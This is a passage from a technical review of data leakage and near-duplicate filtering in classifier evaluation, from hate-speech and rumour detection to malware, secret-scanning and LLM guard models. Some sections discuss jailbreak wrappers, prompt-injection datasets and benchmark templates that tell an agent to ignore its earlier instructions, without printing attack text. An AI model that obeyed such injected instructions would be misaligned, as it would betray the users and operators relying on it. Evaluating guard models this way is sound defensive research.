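Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a judge to test whether the usual filters work. They looked for semantic duplicates of public benchmark problems in about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, consisting of all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming set.

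They then applied published filters to the confirmed pairs. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for matching strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs but only 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, combined with thirteen-word containment, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

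The broad definition explains part of this failure. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different descriptions and shared only the underlying algorithm, so comparing their wording could not have matched them. But the filters also missed much easier cases. About 15% of the pairs were almost word-for-word restatements, more than all the filters together removed.

To find out whether such duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original problems in both. The duplicates came with worked solutions by a stronger model. As a comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on the texts in its training data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark but were not duplicates. This table gives accuracy on the half without duplicates, with ranges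 where they tried several versions:

| Training data | MuSR (murder mysteries) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact duplicates of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by up to 22 points on problems the model had never seen in any form, while texts that were only similar made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 7 points on MBPP and did not rise on ZebraLogic. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained exact copies of about half of the test, an error its developers have since fixed.

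Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned the benchmark's style more than a general skill, but the evidence is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the test they paired with MuSR, so a smaller gain in skill would have been hard to detect, and semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

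A further experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. For each MuSR problem in one half of the benchmark, the researchers included four semantic duplicates in a training set of 10,000 examples, matching the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell late in training.

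These results come from reasoning and coding benchmarks, and the models learned from full solutions. The gains may not be the same size for harmful-content classifiers, which usually learn from a single label. The results do cast doubt on the inflation formula's assumption that accuracy on uncopied examples is fixed. If duplicates of some test examples also improve accuracy on the rest, the total inflation can exceed the limit that d implies, and comparing copied examples with uncopied ones will miss part of it.

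### Moving the threshold

Yang's audit shows how much a reported rate can depend on the threshold alone. It compared 1,679 training records with 500 test problems, after a conventional clean-up had already removed duplicates from the training pool:

| Rule | Training records flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard only, at 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 | 56 | 3.3% |
| Jaccard, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 79 | 4.7% |
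| Jaccard, or cosine of at least 0.85 | 148 | 8.8% |
| Jaccard, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 455 | 27.1% |

Changing the Jaccard threshold did not change the count, because all 56 matches were exact once Yang had standardised the text. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 increased the count almost sixfold.

These records passed a threshold but are not confirmed duplicates, and the share that are real duplicates can vary widely. Among the SciInstruct candidates, the judge accepted all 17 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, but only 7.9% of those between 0.90 and 0.95 and 1.5% of those between 0.85 and 0.87. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would not have solved the problem, because it would have missed 107 of the 134 duplicates that the judge accepted (80%).

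A threshold that works for one training set may not work for another. Yang used the same embedding model and a cut-off of 0.85 to compare two training sets with PhyX, a physics test. Manual inspection confirmed that all 69 records flagged in one set were near-duplicates, while the judge accepted 46 of the 703 pairs flagged in the other, SciInstruct. Spiesberger and colleagues, using a different embedding model and their broader definition, found that 60–85% of programming pairs scoring above 0.8 were duplicates, and they suggest a practical cut-off of 0.5 to 0.6.

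The measured overlap also depends on whether it is counted as a share of training records, as in Yang's percentages, or of test examples, as in d. In another training pool, of 2,433 problems, Yang removed 87 (3.6%) because they overlapped with a 60-problem physics test. Those 87 matched 52 of the 60 test problems, or 87%. A developer who reported only the 3.6% would make the test look nearly free of overlap.

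Collections of harmful requests are just as sensitive to the threshold. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and that only about 11% were unique at 0.85.

### One word apart, with opposite labels

In most text collections, a threshold that is too loose discards some useful data. In misuse detection, it can also remove the most important examples, because a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a word or two.

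Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built large datasets of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests to test classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". The two share ten of their fourteen distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.71, and six of their fourteen distinct three-word sequences, or 0.43. The alarm questions, which mean the same thing, scored 0.78 and 0.50 on these measures. The true duplicates therefore scored only slightly higher than the pair with opposite labels, and there is no reason to expect duplicates to score higher in other comparisons.

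Many of Wu and Wei's pairs differ more than this one, and the median pair has seven changed words. But they also placed both members of a pair inside the same jailbreak template. Putting a 200-word template before both printer requests would raise the Jaccard similarity of their three-word sequences from 0.43 to 0.96. Embeddings probably don't help much to tell the two requests apart, since the topic and most of the wording are the same.

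Developers write these pairs because classifiers tend to rely on alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes XSTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a Python process?". A classifier that reacts to the word "kill" would wrongly flag that prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a training set that pairs each narrow type of harmful request with harmless prompts on the same topic, which make up 48% of its 1.26 million examples. A request about committing arson, for example, may share the word "accelerant" with a fire investigator's question.

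If one member of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test set, deleting the training example as a near-duplicate leaves the classifier with one less example of where the boundary lies. Oblakov and colleagues found that a strict near-match rule removed too many harmless Russian examples written to match harmful topics. At the stage that produced most of their training data, they deleted only exact matches of whole messages at least 40 characters long and flagged near matches for review.

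Deleting the test example is no better, because it makes the test easier. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets a simple classifier could predict the labels from the words alone, regardless of their order. That shortcut fails on boundary pairs, so if they are removed from the test, a classifier that has learned little more than a list of suspicious words may still score well.

Keeping a pair of near-duplicates with opposite labels in the data but counting it as leakage is misleading, because such pairs tend to lower the score. A developer can avoid much of this confusion by comparing labels as well as texts. Matches with the same label may be leakage, but a person needs to read those with opposite labels, because some will be deliberate pairs and others labelling mistakes.

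Developers do not need a similarity threshold for pairs they wrote themselves. Wu and Wei used a group split that kept each harmless twin with its harmful request, which preserves boundary examples in both the training and test data. Such a split cannot link requests that came from different public datasets, so finding near-duplicates among those still requires a search.

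## Experiments that remove or add duplicates

Once a threshold determines which training examples count as copies, the most direct way to measure how much they raise the score is to train a classifier with and without them and test both versions on the same examples. Mu and colleagues did this in 2024 for classifiers of social-media posts. Their models are much smaller than today's guard models, but several of their datasets are standard tests of hate-speech detection.

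### One test set, three training sets

The study covered 20 datasets, five in each of four areas: offensive language, misinformation, stance (whether a post supports or opposes something), and a mixed group of complaints, sarcasm and sentiment. Eighteen contained exact duplicates, and the creators of only five had mentioned removing any. One dataset was incomplete, so the experiment used the other 19.

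For each dataset, they replaced user names and links with placeholders and set aside a random 20% of the posts for testing. They trained a classifier on the other 80%, then retrained it after removing exact duplicates of test posts, and again after also removing near-duplicates of test posts. They used the same test set each time. For English they used BERTweet, a small language model pretrained on tweets, and averaged each score over three training runs with different random seeds.

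The researchers treated two posts as near-duplicates if the edit distance between them was within a threshold of 20. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) uses the same threshold on rumour datasets and describes it as a difference of two or three words, so the edits are evidently to characters. For a tweet of 80 characters, 20 edits correspond to an edit similarity of 0.75. The rule is too loose for very short posts. Any two posts of fewer than 20 characters pass it regardless of content, because 19 edits are enough to turn one into the other. Some of the removed training posts may therefore have been unrelated to the test posts they matched.

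The rule finds a lot of repetition. In Waseem, a hate-speech dataset, removing exact duplicates leaves 98.0% of the 16,909 posts, and removing near-duplicates leaves 79.0%. The figures for HatEval, another hate-speech dataset, are 98.3% and 91.0%. In Founta, a large collection of abusive and ordinary tweets, 87.3% remain after the removal of exact duplicates alone. The table gives F1, in percent, for these three datasets and four rumour datasets:

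| Dataset | Posts | All training posts | No exact duplicates | No near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (hate speech) | 16,909 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Founta (abuse) | 99,996 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 19,600 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Twitter 15 (rumours) | 1,490 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Twitter 16 (rumours) | 818 | 62.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| PHEME (rumours) | 5,802 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
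| Weibo (rumours, Chinese) | 4,664 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Removing copies made no statistically significant difference on the five offensive-language datasets. The largest fall was 1.2 points, on Waseem, and HatEval scores rose by about two points. But on Twitter 16, F1 fell by almost 20 points.

After Mu and colleagues removed exact duplicates, F1 fell on 13 of the 19 datasets by their printed averages (they count 14), and the fall was significant on five. Their significance test compares only three training runs per condition, which makes small effects hard to detect. These results are compatible with duplicates inflating F1 on a hate-speech dataset by about one point, but not by ten.

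### Why one rumour dataset collapsed

The amount of duplication does not explain the difference. Removing near-duplicates leaves 90.5% of Twitter 16 but only 71.2% of Weibo, the lowest share of the 20 datasets, yet the Weibo score hardly changed. In the inflation formula, the difference comes from how often the classifier would misjudge the copied posts if it had never seen their copies.

Rumours are a special case because their labels often apply to whole events. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, describe how researchers built Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 by taking events that fact-checkers had already assessed, collecting posts by keyword, and giving every post about an event the same label. The largest event in Twitter 15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker, with 80 posts, all labelled "true". His name appears in 78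 of them. A classifier that has learned to associate the name with the label will get these posts right without learning anything about rumours in general. If its training data contains nothing about the event, it has very little evidence for the label, because true and false reports can be worded in the same way.

A classifier can learn from thousands of unrelated training posts that a particular slur usually indicates hate speech, so it can often classify a test post correctly without having seen a copy of it.

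Wu and Hooi tested the event explanation by keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split. They ran eight existing models on datasets with four labels of roughly equal frequency, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. On Twitter 16, the models' accuracy fell from 72.7–90.2% to 28.8–44.3%. On PHEME, whose creators labelled each post separately, it fell from 58.3–69.2% to 37.3–43.4%. The smaller drop on PHEME fits the explanation, although the models started from lower scores there.

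The 2023 study by Mu and colleagues makes it possible to separate close copies from other posts about the same event. They reduced each dataset to two labels and trained BERT, a small general-purpose language model, on a random split. They then repeated the test with a chronological split, training on older posts and testing on newer ones. The accuracies below follow from their counts of correct and incorrect predictions:

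| Dataset | Test posts with a near-duplicate in training (random split) | Accuracy on those posts | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy with a chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 23% | 100% | 89% | 57% |
| Twitter 16 | 31% | 96% | 93% | 59% |
| PHEME | 16% | 92% | 86% | 74% |
| Weibo | 14% | 97% | 92% | 89% |

On Twitter 16, BERT did almost as well on posts without a near-duplicate as on those with one, but its accuracy on newer posts was not much better than a coin toss. Removing the copied posts from the random test set would still have left a measured accuracy of 93%. Most of the advantage of the random split must therefore come from something other than near-duplicates, probably differently worded posts about the same events. Changes in topics and language over time may also explain part of the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found that training on duplicates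 of half of a reasoning benchmark raised scores on the other half.

This also explains how removing near-duplicates from PHEME could have much less effect than testing on new events. Removing near-duplicates lowered F1 by 0.9 points in the 2024 experiment. In the 2023 study, BERT scored 84.8% with a random split and 70.7% when tested on events missing from its training data, a drop of 14.1 points. PHEME covers only nine events, with about 640 posts on each, so the training data still contains many posts about an event after the near-duplicates are removed. Twitter 16 covers 182 events with an average of 4.5 posts each, so removing the near-duplicates of a single test post could remove most of the training posts about that event.

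Twitter 15 fits this account less well. Its labels also belong to events, it has only five posts per event on average, and the models that Wu and Hooi tested did just as badly when they separated its events. But removing near-duplicates lowered scores by 3.3 points on Twitter 15, compared with 19.6 on Twitter 16, so something else must have contributed to the larger fall.

Twitter 16 is the smallest of the 20 datasets, which may explain why its F1 fell. Training on so few posts is unreliable. Mu and colleagues had about 590 posts to train on after setting aside a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop. They processed 64 posts at a time for at most ten passes, so they updated the model's parameters no more than 100 times. A small dataset need not be vulnerable, however, since F1 did not fall on a set of 3,449 posts labelled for complaints, even though removing near-duplicates leaves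 only 82.5% of it.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the main experiment used too few training passes. The researchers saved the model after each of the last five passes, and its Twitter 16 scores were still rising at the tenth. The best saved versions scored 75.3% when trained with duplicates and 67.2% when trained without exact duplicates, compared with 62.6% and 51.9% in the main experiment. Removing exact duplicates lowered the score in both experiments, but the size of the drop evidently depends on details of the training.

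Removing near-duplicates also leaves fewer examples to learn from, and Mu and colleagues did not control for this by removing an equal number of randomly chosen posts that are not copies of test posts. Larson and Leach checked the effect of training-set size in their malware study and found that it did not explain the lower scores. But their training sets contained thousands of images, and losing a few dozen examples matters more when there are only 590. Scores on Twitter 16 therefore probably collapsed both because the removal took away clues about specific events and because the training set was barely large enough to begin with.

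The effect on Founta may instead be near zero because helpful and misleading copies cancelled out, as Awal and colleagues found that most retweets in this dataset had inconsistent labels. Without separate results for each kind of copy, we can't tell whether this happened or the copies had no effect. The rise on HatEval could also come from removing misleading copies. It could also be chance, because scores for the original training set varied more from run to run than those for the other two.

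### Effects on model rankings

Even if a leaky test set inflates every classifier's score, it might still mislead developers about which classifier is better. Mu and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates changed the ranking of models on 17 of the 19 datasets. However, the models they ranked were five versions of a single classifier, saved after successive passes through the training data. On HatEval, the best and worst of the five were 0.84 points apart. With gaps this small, retraining on the unchanged data might also have changed the order, and the researchers did not check whether it would.

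Their comparison with GPT-4o is more informative. GPT-4o classified the posts from instructions alone, without training on the datasets, so removing duplicates from the training data could not affect its score. On a dataset of attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, BERTweet led GPT-4o by 3.1 points of F1 when it trained on all posts, but by only 1.4 when it trained without near-duplicates. On a dataset of attitudes to US election candidates, the lead shrank from 5.7 points to 3.5, although that drop was not statistically significant. Comparisons between a fine-tuned guard model and a general-purpose model working from a prompt are likely to have the same kind of bias, because leaked training labels can help only the fine-tuned model.

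### Similarity and scores in other language tasks

Elangovan and colleagues studied five datasets, three of them for extracting information from scientific and technical texts. They represented each text by its word counts, leaving out very common words, and found the training text with the highest cosine similarity to each test text.

Their clearest result comes from AIMed, a dataset for detecting which proteins interact. A sentence that mentions several proteins produces several examples, which differ only in which pair of proteins is marked. A random split therefore puts many of the same sentences in both the training and test data. When the researchers kept all examples from the same document together, the average similarity between a test example and its closest training example, measured on three-word sequences, fell from 0.73 to 0.21. F1 fell by 13 to 14 points for each of the three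 models they tried. For BioBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical text, it fell from 77.9% to 64.4%. Repeated sentences may not account for all of this loss, because splitting by document also keeps other sentences from the test documents, which share vocabulary and subject, out of the training data.

For the other four datasets, they trained BERT once and compared its scores on test texts at different levels of similarity:

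| Dataset and task | Average similarity | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC2GM, finding gene names (F1) | 0.33 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| ChEMU, finding chemicals in patents (F1) | 0.68 | – | 85.6 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| BC3ACT, recognising texts about protein interactions (F1) | 0.27 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 63.0 | – |
| SST2, judging film reviews as positive or negative (accuracy) | 0.46 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 96.8 |

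Scores mostly rose with similarity, but there were exceptions. The BC2GM score dropped in the highest band, which contains only 47 of 5,000 test sentences. The model missed gene names in several sentences that also appeared word for word in its training data. On BC3ACT, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 77.5% while F1 rose. Elangovan and colleagues suggest this happened because positive examples were more similar to the training data than negative ones, and were much rarer in the test set than in training.

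The film reviews are closest in form to harmful-content classification, since the model assigns one of two labels to a short text. The apparent effect in these reviews depends on a few unusual examples, as the lowest similarity band holds 1.1% of the test set and the highest 3.5%. When the researchers divided the reviews into four equal groups by similarity, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1% and did not rise steadily. The similarity measure is also a poor fit for this task because it gives a perfect score to "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie", which have opposite labels.

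These comparisons don't show what removing the similar training texts would do. Texts that resemble the training data may simply be easier to classify, as the copied texts were in the earlier worked example. Only the AIMed result comes from changing the split and retraining.

### Secrets in code and malware images

Recent studies of security classifiers report larger effects than the hate-speech experiments do. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a dataset for training models to find passwords, access keys and other secrets that programmers left in their code. They compared the 200 characters on either side of each candidate secret. Of the 97,479 samples, 22.0% were unique, 69.3% were exact duplicates and 8.7% were near-duplicates.

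One study trained four classifiers to detect secrets in code, using a subset of 23,352 samples, of which 31.6% were unique. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for random ones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, scored 0.89 on the full subset, 0.77 after exact duplicates were removed, and 0.65 when the test contained only unique samples. Its recall fell from 86% to 56%, so the test with the most leakage would not have revealed that the classifier misses almost half of the secrets in unfamiliar code. GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code, scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.90 under the same three conditions.

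Unlike Mu and colleagues, Soltaniani and Ghafari changed the test set along with the training data. Code that occurs only once may be more unusual and harder to classify, which would lower the scores even without leakage. The drops of 0.24 for the random forest and 0.07 for GraphCodeBERT may therefore overstate the inflation caused by leakage. The difference between the two drops is more informative, because both classifiers were tested on the same data.

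Larson and Leach measured the overlap between the official training and test splits of four malware-image datasets. In three of them, between 36.2% and 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near-duplicate in the training set. In the fourth, Dumpware10, 14.6% did. MalNet-Tiny's creators had discarded repeated program files, but 14.9% of its test images still matched a training image pixel for pixel, because different files can produce identical images.

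One experiment measured the effect of duplicates on accuracy by training an image classifier on seven datasets, first with a random split and then with a split without duplicates. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of them. On MaleVis, which had the highest overlap of the four official splits, it fell from 96.4% to 90.3%, and on MalNet-Tiny from 78.7% to 70.3%. The drops on the other two datasets were not significant. One of these, Malimg, had near-duplicates in training for about a third of its test images, but accuracy was 99.6% with them and 99.1% without. Because the classifier labeled nearly all the images correctly without duplicates, adding them could raise accuracy very little.

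They also repeated the MaleVis experiment with different similarity thresholds. Accuracy fell at every threshold, by 3.7 points when only images with identical fingerprints counted as duplicates and by 7.3 points under the loosest threshold. The choice of threshold can therefore nearly double the measured inflation. The new splits also changed the mix of malware families in the test set, which may account for part of the drops.

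### Adding test examples to the training data

Researchers can also create leakage on purpose. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did this with CodeT5+, a language model for code, on three datasets for detecting security flaws in software. They trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on a separate 20%. They then trained further versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test examples added to the training data.

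Adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as the researchers added more. The inflation formula predicts the same pattern for accuracy if each leaked example helps by about the same amount. A gain this large is possible only when the classifier makes many mistakes without leakage. On Malimg, where it makes hardly any, the same share of leaked examples could not have raised accuracy by even one percentage point.

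This experiment probably overestimates the effect near-duplicates would have on the same task. The leaked examples were exact copies of test examples with the same labels, and the model passed over its training data ten times. Near-duplicates differ in wording and sometimes in label. Each addition also enlarged the training set, and the researchers did not compare this with adding the same number of new examples from elsewhere.

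Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 to see how often leakage affects published research. They judged leakage to be present in 15 papers, present in part of the work in five, and likely in another 27, a total of 47 (65%). Only ten of these discussed the problem.

That figure covers any training data that would be unavailable in practice, including test examples in a language model's pretraining data, so it is not an estimate of near-duplicate leakage. The reviewers marked leakage as likely if, for example, a test set had been public before the model's training ended, which does not confirm that the model was trained on it. In a follow-up, they gave seven language models the first half of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the vulnerability datasets, and no model completed any of them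 correctly or even approximately. The test found no sign of leakage where the reviewers might have suspected it, although a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Fifteen papers, or 21%, is the safer figure for leakage that affected a paper's results throughout, but it also includes kinds of leakage other than near-duplicates.

### From small classifiers to guard models

The design that Mu and colleagues used can establish cause and effect. The test examples stay the same, so a reliable change in the score must come from the change in the training data. But the result applies to one model, one dataset and one definition of a near-duplicate. None of these experiments trained a guard model built on a large language model, and it is unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller for such a model.

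A more capable model should benefit less from copies, because it can already recognise most harmful requests. The results for secret detection are consistent with this, since GraphCodeBERT lost far less than the random forest. Among the malware classifiers, simple methods also lost more than neural networks when Larson and Leach removed duplicates. One simple method, which looked up the most similar training image, lost 17 to 34 points on the five affected datasets. However, large models can memorise individual examples more easily, and developers use the hardest requests to tell good guard models apart. A copy in the training data can help most on those requests.

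Harmful requests may have an equivalent of the Paul Walker posts. If every training example that uses a particular jailbreak template is harmful, a guard model can learn to flag the template and ignore the request inside it. Removing the near-duplicates of a test prompt might still leave many training prompts that contain recognisable parts of the same template, much as it left hundreds of posts about each event in PHEME. An experiment on guard models would therefore have to test removing every training example that uses a template, as well as removing only near-duplicates, and compare each with removing an equal number of unrelated examples.

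## Overlap audits of prompt and output classifiers

An experiment like that on a guard model would remove many examples, because developers pool attack prompts from many public sources and the pools are repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions, including near-duplicates.

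Some of the twenty datasets come from public competitions, and the merged corpus includes every distinct submission. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two of these competitions, LLMail-Inject and SaTML CTF, achieved their objective. Contestants whose attack fails are likely to change a few words and try again, so near-duplicates are probably most common in the competition data. Where the text allows it, Damianakis and Psounis also separate the reusable attack template from the request it carries. Developers could use that separation to avoid splitting attacks built on the same template between training and test data.

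Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, counted near-duplicates in a smaller collection of 25,000 prompts, half of them harmful, which they use to test a gateway that screens the tool calls of AI agents. Most of the prompts come from the project's own generator. They sorted the prompts into 21,807 groups using MinHash, followed by a check for a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Keeping one prompt per group would discard 3,193 prompts, or 12.8%.

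Between 12.8% and 25.5% of the prompts have a near-copy somewhere in the collection. The share is lowest if all the copies form one huge group and highest if they all come in pairs. In a random split with 80% for training, between 13% and 20% of the test prompts would have a near-copy in the training data. If a classifier would get 90% of those prompts right anyway, leakage could add at most two points to its overall accuracy.

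The copies also affected a test of statistical significance. Switching off the gateway component that compares inputs with stored attack patterns made a significant difference when Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treated every prompt as independent (p = 0.018), but not when they treated each group as a unit (p = 0.09).

### Repeated prompts in output data

Overlap is far greater in datasets that pair each prompt with several answers, such as PKU-SafeRLHF. If each prompt has six answers and a random 90% of the prompt-answer pairs are used for training, the chance that none of the other five answers to a test pair's prompt are in the training data is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The share of copied examples, d, is then close to 1, which makes the formula's upper limit on inflation too loose to be useful.

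A shared prompt helps a classifier more when it predicts the label better. If half the prompts get harmful answers 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a classifier that ignored the answers and remembered only which half each prompt belonged to would score 90% on a random split. If every prompt had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, it would score 50%.

To estimate roughly how much a classifier can gain by remembering prompts, developers can train one on the prompts alone and compare its accuracy under a random split with its accuracy under a split that keeps all examples of the same prompt on one side. Those who use a dataset's released training and test parts should first check whether any prompt occurs in both, which requires only exact matching.

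When Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on responses, they gave it each reply without the original prompt, as if a user had written it. This ruled out one kind of leakage, since memorized prompts could not have raised the scores. In normal use, however, the model receives the whole dialogue, so the test measured a slightly different task from the one the guard performs.

### Searching for exact wording

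The simplest overlap audit is a search for long runs of identical words. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one for Tri-Guard, a guard model that takes an AI agent's next planned step as input and outputs an instruction to proceed, revise the plan or refuse. They tested Tri-Guard on two agent-safety benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm, where the model and the system around it reduced the average attack success rate from 74% to 10%.

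Sun and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing the training text with six groups of benchmark text, including task descriptions and tool descriptions. Many single words overlapped, as one would expect, but the overlap fell quickly for longer sequences and reached 0% at ten words. They conclude that their results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

The check for shared ten-word sequences is too weak to support that conclusion. Many of the training tasks came from public datasets, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and GPT-5.4 rewrote them as longer tasks for agents. Rewriting breaks up ten-word sequences even when the underlying request stays the same. Filters of this type also missed most of the known duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

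The six groups also leave out the attack templates. In the ASB tests, every injected instruction comes inside one of two fixed templates that tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Tri-Guard's training data also contains injection templates, from an older benchmark called InjecAgent. If the two sets of templates are similar, Tri-Guard may have learned to recognise the template, and the search would not have revealed this.

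### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

Oblakov and colleagues published a much more thorough audit in September 2026. They trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 464,092 Russian and English examples, and searched for overlap twice. While assembling the training data, they compared candidate examples with four held-out test sets, using three-word sequences after dropping the four-character rule. After training, they compared all 736,803 texts in the training corpus with nearly every test set they had used for scoring.

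They also checked the second search by planting test items in the training corpus. These items scored a containment of 1.000, and versions with 20% of the text cut off scored at least 0.70. The search can therefore find exact and shortened copies, but the check did not cover reworded ones.

Four test sets had substantial overlap. The table also shows what happened when Oblakov and colleagues dropped overlapping items from each test and scored the same model again:

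| Test set | Share of items with overlap | Score on full set | Score after dropping items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.8229 | 0.8230 without exact matches, 0.809 at the strictest cut |
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | recall 0.999 | changed by less than 0.001 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall 0.806 | 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 0.51 | changed by up to 0.017 |

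Aegis-2.0, a public dataset from Nvidia, was one of four sets that the first search was meant to protect from overlap with the training data. Even so, 176 of its 1,964 test prompts matched a training text word for word, not counting greetings and other trivial matches. The removal rules varied between stages, and the main stage deleted only long exact matches. By contrast, the main search found only three exact matches, all two-word greetings, in two Russian test sets that the team assembled itself.

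The Russian injection set overlaps with the training data because it was not among the four protected sets and the team also trained on its source repository. In S-Eval, all the overlap is in one category of attack, whose publicly available jailbreak wrappers appear verbatim in the training data. The model was therefore trained on these templates, but not necessarily on the requests inside them.

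### What the rescoring can show

Most scores barely changed, but this does not establish that leakage had little effect. Oblakov and colleagues compared the model's score on the full test with its score on the uncopied items, which is an unreliable measure of how much leakage inflated the score. They did not retrain the model without the overlapping texts.

In the Aegis-2.0 result, dropping the 199 prompts that exactly matched training data left F1 almost unchanged. On the full set, the model missed about 218 of 1,059 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 144 of 905 harmless ones. If the 199 copies had the same mix of labels as the full set and the model had classified them all correctly, all its errors would have fallen on the other 1,765 prompts, and F1 on those would have been about 0.80. It was 0.82, so the model evidently misjudged a good number of prompts that it had trained on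 word for word.

The training labels may have differed from the test labels. Oblakov and colleagues took the labels from the original datasets without having people check them again. Two passes through the data may also have been too few for a small model to memorise individual prompts. Comparing the two labels for each matched pair would help decide between these explanations.

The strictest cut dropped prompts that shared at least half of their word sequences with a training text, and F1 fell to 0.809 on the remaining 1,570 prompts. This drop may have nothing to do with leakage either. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test, and removing prompts can change that proportion. If it fell from 54% to 49%, F1 would drop to 0.809 even if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

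Removing the overlapping items from S-Eval eliminated a whole type of attack. Recall was 0.996 on that type and 0.784 on the 9,000 remaining attacks. How much the overlap inflated overall recall depends on how many of the removed attacks the model would have caught if it had never seen their wrappers. If it would have caught 78.4% of them, the same share as of the remaining attacks, the inflation is 2.1 points. The inflation would be close to zero if the wrappers are easy to recognise without training on them, and 5.0 points if the model would have caught only half of the removed attacks.

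The Russian injection set shows the problem most clearly. The model missed only four of its 4,417 attacks, so recall will stay near 1 whichever items are dropped. About 1,197 of the attacks overlap with the training data. If a model trained without those texts caught 90% of them, its overall recall would be about 0.972. Leakage would then have added 2.7 points, but rescoring without the overlapping items would still have shown no change. Oblakov and colleagues say that the 0.999 recall is not an independent estimate of generalisation.

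The figure of 27.1% is a minimum because the search misses translated copies and copies with altered spelling. The search found overlap for only 0.07% of an English test set that contains translations of the same 4,417 attacks.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall on the English version was 0.88. The 12-point gap between the Russian and English versions may not be the effect of leakage, because other guard models also scored differently on the two. The smallest Qwen3Guard model caught 89% of the attacks in Russian and 73% in English, a wider gap than HiveTraceGuard-Pro's.

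A set of 156 Russian attack requests provides somewhat better evidence. The team reserved it before development began and tested the finished model on it once. The model caught 91% of the requests, including all 22 prompt injections. Of the 14 it missed, 12 were jailbreaks. The first overlap search covered this set but the second did not, so the amount of remaining overlap is unknown.

### Comparisons between guard models

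Leakage can also distort a ranking when it benefits some models more than others. Oblakov and colleagues compared fifteen guard models in detail. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 had the highest F1 on Aegis-2.0 prompts, at 0.87. Its training data derives partly from Aegis-2.0 and overlaps with the Aegis-2.0 test data. Four other models scored 0.86, so even a one-point benefit from leakage could have decided first place. The Nvidia model ranked ninth of the fifteen by average score across all the tests.

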